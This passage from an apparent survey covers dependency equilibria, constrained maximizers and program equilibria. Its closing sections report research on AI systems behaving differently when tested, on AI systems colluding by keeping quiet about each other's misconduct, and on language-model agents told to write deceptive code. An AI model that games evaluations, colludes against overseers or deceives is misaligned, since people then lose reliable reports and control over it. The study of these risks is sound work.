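If Ann cooperates, Bob does too with probability 3/4, so her expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, so her expected payoff is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. Ann is therefore indifferent between the two choices, and so is Bob.

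This is one of a family of equilibria in which each player cooperates with the same probability x, for any x from 0 to 1. The probability that both cooperate is x(1 + x)/2, and each player expects a payoff of 1 + x. The family runs from certain mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium, to certain mutual cooperation, which is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium. Spohn also found an asymmetric family. At one extreme, Ann cooperates with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 1, while Bob cooperates with probability 1/3 and expects 2. Superrational players could not play this way, because they would make the same choice.

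When x is 1, Ann never defects, so the probability that Bob would cooperate if she did is undefined. Spohn addresses this by treating the equilibrium as the limit of distributions in which every combination of acts has a positive probability. These distributions determine what Ann would expect from an act she is certain not to perform, as f does for Halpern and Pass. How best to handle such cases is still open. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that under a stricter definition, some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

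### How they compare with translucent equilibria

Both theories permit mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and both keep every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game under Spohn's definition. If nobody randomizes, every dependency equilibrium is also individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself. This is because she does at least as well as she would expect to do by any alternative, and so at least as well as that alternative's worst payoff. Theorem 4.3 requires only individual rationality of players who know each other's strategies and have ordinary common belief of rationality.

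Spohn's definition lets a player expect the others to act in ways that would not be rational for them. It therefore permits (2, 2), which CCBR excludes, in the game where players announce numbers up to 3.

The theories also treat mixtures differently. In Spohn's first family, cooperating raises the probability of the other's cooperation by exactly 1/2, which is c/b for his payoffs. In Capraro and Halpern's terms, this means αβ = c/b, whereas a translucent cooperator needs αβ to be at least c/b. Spohn gives a player only one belief for each act, so a player who might perform either act must expect the same payoff from both. Translucent cooperators and defectors start from different intentions and can disagree about what defecting would lead to, so each can strictly prefer their own act.

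Using a single distribution for everyone rules out some combinations of beliefs that translucent players can have. Suppose Ann and Bob can each stay at home or go to one of two cafés. If both stay at home, they get 1 each. If only one stays at home, that player gets 0. Ann gets 3 from going out, or 0 if Bob is at the same café. Bob gets 3 from going out, or 0 if Ann is at the other café.

Translucent players can both stay at home. Ann fears that if she went out, Bob would follow her to the same café, and Bob fears that if he went out, Ann would go to the other one. The function f can represent both fears because it treats Ann's switches separately from Bob's. But no dependency equilibrium keeps both players at home for certain. Deterring Ann would require a probability of at least 2/3 that she meets Bob if she goes out, and deterring Bob would require a probability of at least 2/3 that Ann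 is at the other café if he goes out. Given that both are out, they would then have to be together with probability at least 2/3 and apart with probability at least 2/3, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

Correlation in a single distribution also works in both directions, so if Ann's choice is evidence about Bob's, his is evidence about hers. But leaks can go only one way. If firm 1's boardroom is leaky and firm 2's is soundproof, firm 1 has a reason to hold back and firm 2 has none. Halpern and Pass's model can represent this difference directly.

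Dependency equilibria don't give much sharper predictions than CCBR. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, but the set that contains its dependency equilibria has many dimensions. But the concept is useful where nothing can leak. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses it to study cooperation between agents of different types whose decisions are correlated, even if they never interact.

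### A common cause

Spohn admits that he put the idea aside for years. It seemed to make little sense, because Ann's choice can't cause Bob's while Bob's causes hers. He answers that two events can be correlated because they share a cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of two criminals who have worked together for years. Each has shaped how the other thinks, and this still affects their choices when the police put them in separate cells.

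They consider the objection that causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention, which cuts the act off from what would otherwise cause it, so the shared past is irrelevant once a prisoner is deciding. They reply that a player's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and that a theory of rational choice should not ignore this. They add that dependency equilibria may appeal to evidential theorists, but one can accept the concept without accepting evidential decision theory.

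Most two-boxers accept that a common cause explains why the players' choices would match. Newcomb's problem has a common cause too, since the chooser's character led to both the prediction and her choice. Causal theorists object that a correlation the chooser can't influence gives her no reason to act, and this objection still applies when the players share a past. Spohn thinks a causal model that includes the chooser's decision situation among the causes can justify one-boxing. But he also says that players are free to break their entanglement, and that they defect if they do.

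Entangled beliefs differ most clearly from translucency when firm 2 has already given its final decision, sealed, to a notary. A translucent firm 1 then sues, because a leak can no longer change firm 2's decision. But if firm 1's beliefs are entangled with firm 2's, it still holds back, because both decisions came from a shared past.

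## Visible dispositions and readable programs

A firm might choose not to sue even after its rival has sealed its decision, because it has a settled policy of cooperating with firms that cooperate. If other firms can recognize this policy, the firm may profit from having it, even though it would earn more on each occasion by suing.

Other firms could learn about firm 1's choice in three ways. They might hear that its board has dropped a plan to hold back. Halpern and Pass model this kind of change of choice. They might know from experience that firm 1 doesn't sue firms that leave it alone, which is a disposition. Or they might read the rule that determines its choice, for example in its bylaws. If the player is software, this rule is its program.

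The difference matters for a firm that has planned to sue all along. Other players can't detect a change of plan, because there was none, but they can still learn of the plan from the firm's disposition or its program.

### Constrained maximizers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked how it can be rational to accept a constraint on pursuing one's own interest. The question arises in situations like the prisoner's dilemma.

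Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what benefits her most, so she defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates if she believes the other player is also a constrained maximizer, and otherwise defects. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

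Which disposition pays more depends on three numbers:

- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of her own kind and cooperates with him.

In all other meetings, both players defect and get 0. With the payoffs b and c, a constrained maximizer expects rp(b − c) − (1 − r)qc, and a straightforward maximizer expects rqb. The constrained maximizer therefore does better if

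p/q > [b + c(1 − r)/r] / (b − c).

For example, let b = 5, c = 1 and r = 0.5. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the constrained maximizer expects 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 and the straightforward maximizer expects 1. If q rises to 0.6, the constrained maximizer expects 1.3 and the straightforward maximizer expects 1.5, so constraint is no longer the better choice. The table shows how large p/q must be for constraint to be better with other payoffs and populations.

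| | 10% constrained | 50% constrained | 90% constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 2c** | 11 | 3 | 2.1 |
| **b = 5c** | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **b = 20c** | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.06 |

The required ratio is always above 1. If people were opaque, a constrained maximizer would trust both kinds of people equally often, so p could not be larger than q and the constraint would never be advantageous.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added the possibility of accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximizer recognizes another who fails to recognize her, so she cooperates and he defects. Suppose a constrained maximizer trusts others of her kind with probability s and straightforward maximizers with probability m. When two constrained maximizers meet, each cooperates with probability s, so each expects s(b − c). The condition is then the same as before, with s/m in place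 of p/q.

We can apply this version to the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in which about 89% of cooperators and 60% of defectors escaped suspicion after a conversation. If the cooperators were constrained maximizers, s/m was about 1.5, and their disposition benefited them as long as b was above a threshold slightly below 4c.

Franssen also objected that the argument fails if people choose their dispositions strategically. It may apply only to one person who enters a population that simply follows rules. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone chooses a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. With b = 5, c = 1, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, being constrained is the better choice only if more than a quarter of the others are constrained too. A population of constrained maximizers and a population of straightforward maximizers can therefore both sustain themselves, just as mutual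 restraint and mutual lawsuits are both translucent equilibria.

### Why not just pretend?

One objection is that a selfish person only needs to appear disposed to cooperate, since she could then benefit from others' trust and still exploit them. Gauthier replied that this would work if people were opaque, but translucent people can't fully control how they appear to others. Some people will see through a pretender and refuse to cooperate with her. He added that constrained maximizers have good reason to become better at telling who shares their disposition.

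In the model, a skilled pretender is a straightforward maximizer with a high q. With b = 5, r = 0.5 and p = 0.8, pretending is the better strategy if it succeeds more than 53% of the time. Gauthier's reply therefore depends on how well people recognize pretence, which philosophical argument alone can't establish.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps: it is rational to acquire the disposition, and once someone has it, it is rational to act on it with similar people. A second objection, made by many critics, accepts the first step but rejects the second. If the other player has already cooperated and can't take it back, defecting still yields c more. Derek Parfit had argued in 1984 that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, so an act may be irrational even if the disposition behind it was worth acquiring.

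Halpern and Pass's theory avoids this problem, because a translucent player cooperates only when she believes cooperating will give her a higher payoff than defecting. But it doesn't explain restraint once firm 2's final decision is with the notary. A constrained maximizer would still hold back at that point if it trusted that firm 2 had done so.

### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, computer programs can have dispositions that others can inspect exactly. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and chooses an action for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had already studied the same kind of game.

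The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both firms in the lawsuit game submit this program, neither sues and both get 0. If firm 1 submits anything else, firm 2's program sues and firm 1 gets at most −19, so the two copies are in equilibrium. Two programs that always sue are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

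This program is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. A more robust program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues study one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

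When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If S has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes S true. The theorem then implies that S has a proof, so the two copies cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that this works if the limit is high enough. No program can exploit DupocBot, because there is no valid proof that a defecting program will cooperate.

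A program that cooperates by default does worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when it meets DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about one into a proof about the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

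Another approach uses simulation. A program can cooperate with a small probability and otherwise run the other program with its own code as the input and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so both cooperate.

### Which outcomes commitments can support

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet studied a similar idea, which they called conditional commitments. Each player can commit to act in a way that depends on the others' commitments, as a shop does when it promises to match its competitors' prices.

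Halpern and Pass summarize both lines of work as showing that program equilibria can support every individually rational outcome, including those in which the players randomize jointly. To support a given outcome, each player submits a program that plays its part in the outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise does whatever most limits the other player's payoff.

Program equilibria allow almost the same outcomes that Theorem 4.3 permits for translucent players, but the minimum payoffs they guarantee differ when players can toss coins. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, a program can toss a coin whose result the other program cannot predict, even after reading the code. Each player can therefore guarantee herself an average of 0, so no program equilibrium gives her less, whereas a translucent player may accept a sure loss of 1.

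The theories also make different assumptions about knowledge and punishment.

| | Translucent players under CCBR | Constrained maximizers | Program equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a player relies on** | Her beliefs about how others would respond | Her judgment of others' dispositions | Programs that read each other's code |
| **What others respond to** | A change from her intended strategy | Her disposition | Her program |
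| **When others punish her** | Only if the punishing act could be rational | If they take her for a straightforward maximizer | Whenever their programs require it |

Halpern and Pass, who treat programs as plans of action, object that the program model requires all players to know one another's programs. In their own model, players need only have beliefs about each other. They add that it isn't clear how to define common belief of rationality in the program model, where researchers have considered only analogues of Nash equilibrium.

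Unlike the closest-state function f, program equilibrium explains where the responses come from. In a program game, anyone can run the programs and see what they do. A firm also doesn't need an intended strategy, because the other firm's program responds to the code it receives, regardless of what the first firm had planned to submit.

### Code that is only partly visible

Players often can't see the full code of each other's programs. They may be able to send questions to a company's AI model without seeing how it works, or they may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial view with a transparency map, which turns the program one player submits into a belief about that program. The other player's program receives this belief instead of the code.

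If the map always identifies the program, the players are playing an ordinary program game. If it produces the same belief for every program, players learn nothing about each other's programs, so submitting a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether a player can change what her program does without changing how it looks. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that looks the same to her opponent and takes that action when it receives that belief. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

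Suppose that two programs cooperate in the lawsuit game. Firm 1 can replace its program with one that looks the same but sues. Firm 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still holds back, and firm 1 gains 1. The two cooperating programs were therefore not in equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can do this, because that player will defect and the other then does better by defecting too.

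If firm 2 sees only how firm 1's program behaves on certain test inputs, firm 1 can submit a program that cooperates in every test and sues in the real game. Such tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this problem to the concern that AI systems may recognize when someone is evaluating them.

This theorem also makes the objection to Gauthier more precise. A perfect pretender looks like a constrained maximizer but defects, so her deviation is undetectable. If everyone could pretend perfectly, visible dispositions would not support any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

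### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation in a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They used prisoner's dilemma payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1.

With full transparency, the library has equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. The researchers simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of programs. Programs with above-average payoffs became more common over time. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

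They then reduced transparency by making each program less certain about which program its opponent had submitted. Its belief gave the most weight to programs similar to the actual one. In one version, programs were similar if they acted alike against most opponents, and in another, if their code had a similar structure. The transparency level t, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average.

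Each program also had a caution level. It cooperated only if its belief assigned at least that probability to programs it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. The table shows the lowest t at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Similar behavior | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
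| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

The thresholds depend on the answer to an unsolved problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues assume that one program can't prove, within its length limit, that another program's search will fail. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. More cautious programs then also have cooperative equilibria in some separate ranges of low transparency.

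Several of these thresholds look high compared with the one in the lawsuit game, where a detection probability α of 5% is enough. The payoffs explain part of the difference. With b = 3 and c = 1, a translucent player who is sure the other will cooperate needs an α of at least 1/3.

The two numbers also measure different things. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information. If four cooperate and four defect, a signal that only separates the two groups supplies one bit, so t is 0.33, yet it would expose every defector. Another signal might identify every program except one cooperating and one defecting program, which it can't tell apart. Then t is about 0.92, but a player could switch between those two programs unnoticed.

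In these experiments, a given program always produces the same belief in its opponent, so the opponent's program either always responds to a particular switch or never does. If each player submits a single program, the size of the penalty makes no difference as long as b is greater than c, because a player gains from a switch that goes unanswered but not from one that leads to mutual defection. A translucent player instead considers both the chance of a response and how much it would lose from one, so a small α can be enough.

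Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds partly because cooperation between AI systems can be harmful. Suppose two systems are assigned to report each other's misconduct, and each would gain by reporting. If they cooperate by staying silent, they collude against the people who rely on their reports. A low threshold would then be a reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other. The researchers expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among advanced language models too, but their experiments used only small, hand-written programs.

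### Observing similarity

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied partial transparency in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). In their games, each program observes only a number measuring how similar the two programs are, and bases its action on it. They showed that, with a suitable measure, observing this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

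A simple case shows how this relates to translucency. Suppose both players submit the policy "cooperate unless we appear different", and the measure never reports a difference between identical policies. Both then cooperate and get b − c. If one player switches to a policy that always defects, the measure reports a difference with probability α. She therefore expects (1 − α)b, and she has no reason to switch if

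αb ≥ c.

In Capraro and Halpern's model of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does best to cooperate too if αb ≥ c. Here c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit to the other player, and α is the probability that the other player would detect a switch to defection and defect in response. A small α is therefore enough if b is large relative to c. False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain. If each player wrongly sees a difference between identical policies with probability e, the condition becomes (α − e)b ≥ (1 − e)c.

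In Ilan Fischer's theory, similarity is only evidence of what the other player will choose. In Oesterheld's games, a player who changes her policy changes the number that the other program observes, so the change can cause that program's response. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the reasoning in these games.

### Language models that exchange programs

Research on program games was almost entirely theoretical until language models could write programs well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can understand strategic code. They gave models 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates.

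The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar names such as "tit for tat". Models made more mistakes about programs that use randomness. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a program equilibrium requires more than 88% accuracy against a known opponent, because a program must respond correctly to any code it receives.

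In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. At each of a match's ten stages, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The programs could read each other's code, and before writing the next one, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponent where it helped.

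The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code to mislead whoever read it, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. They faced a version of the pretender's problem, because the code an opponent reads is also the code that runs, so a deception can work only if the reader misunderstands it. All three types of agent generally scored highest against cooperative agents, who lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

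Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate which types would spread in a population. In the coin game, agents told only to maximize their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compared only three types of agent, so it doesn't rule out that another program could have done better against them.

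It's also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied increasingly on the opponent's earlier moves. Repeated play alone can support this kind of cooperation. An earlier study by Adrian Hutter found that transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not reach cooperative equilibria, so learning agents may need more than access to an opponent's program to cooperate. To isolate the effect of readable code, an experimenter could have language models submit programs for a single round and vary how much of its opponent's code each program receives.
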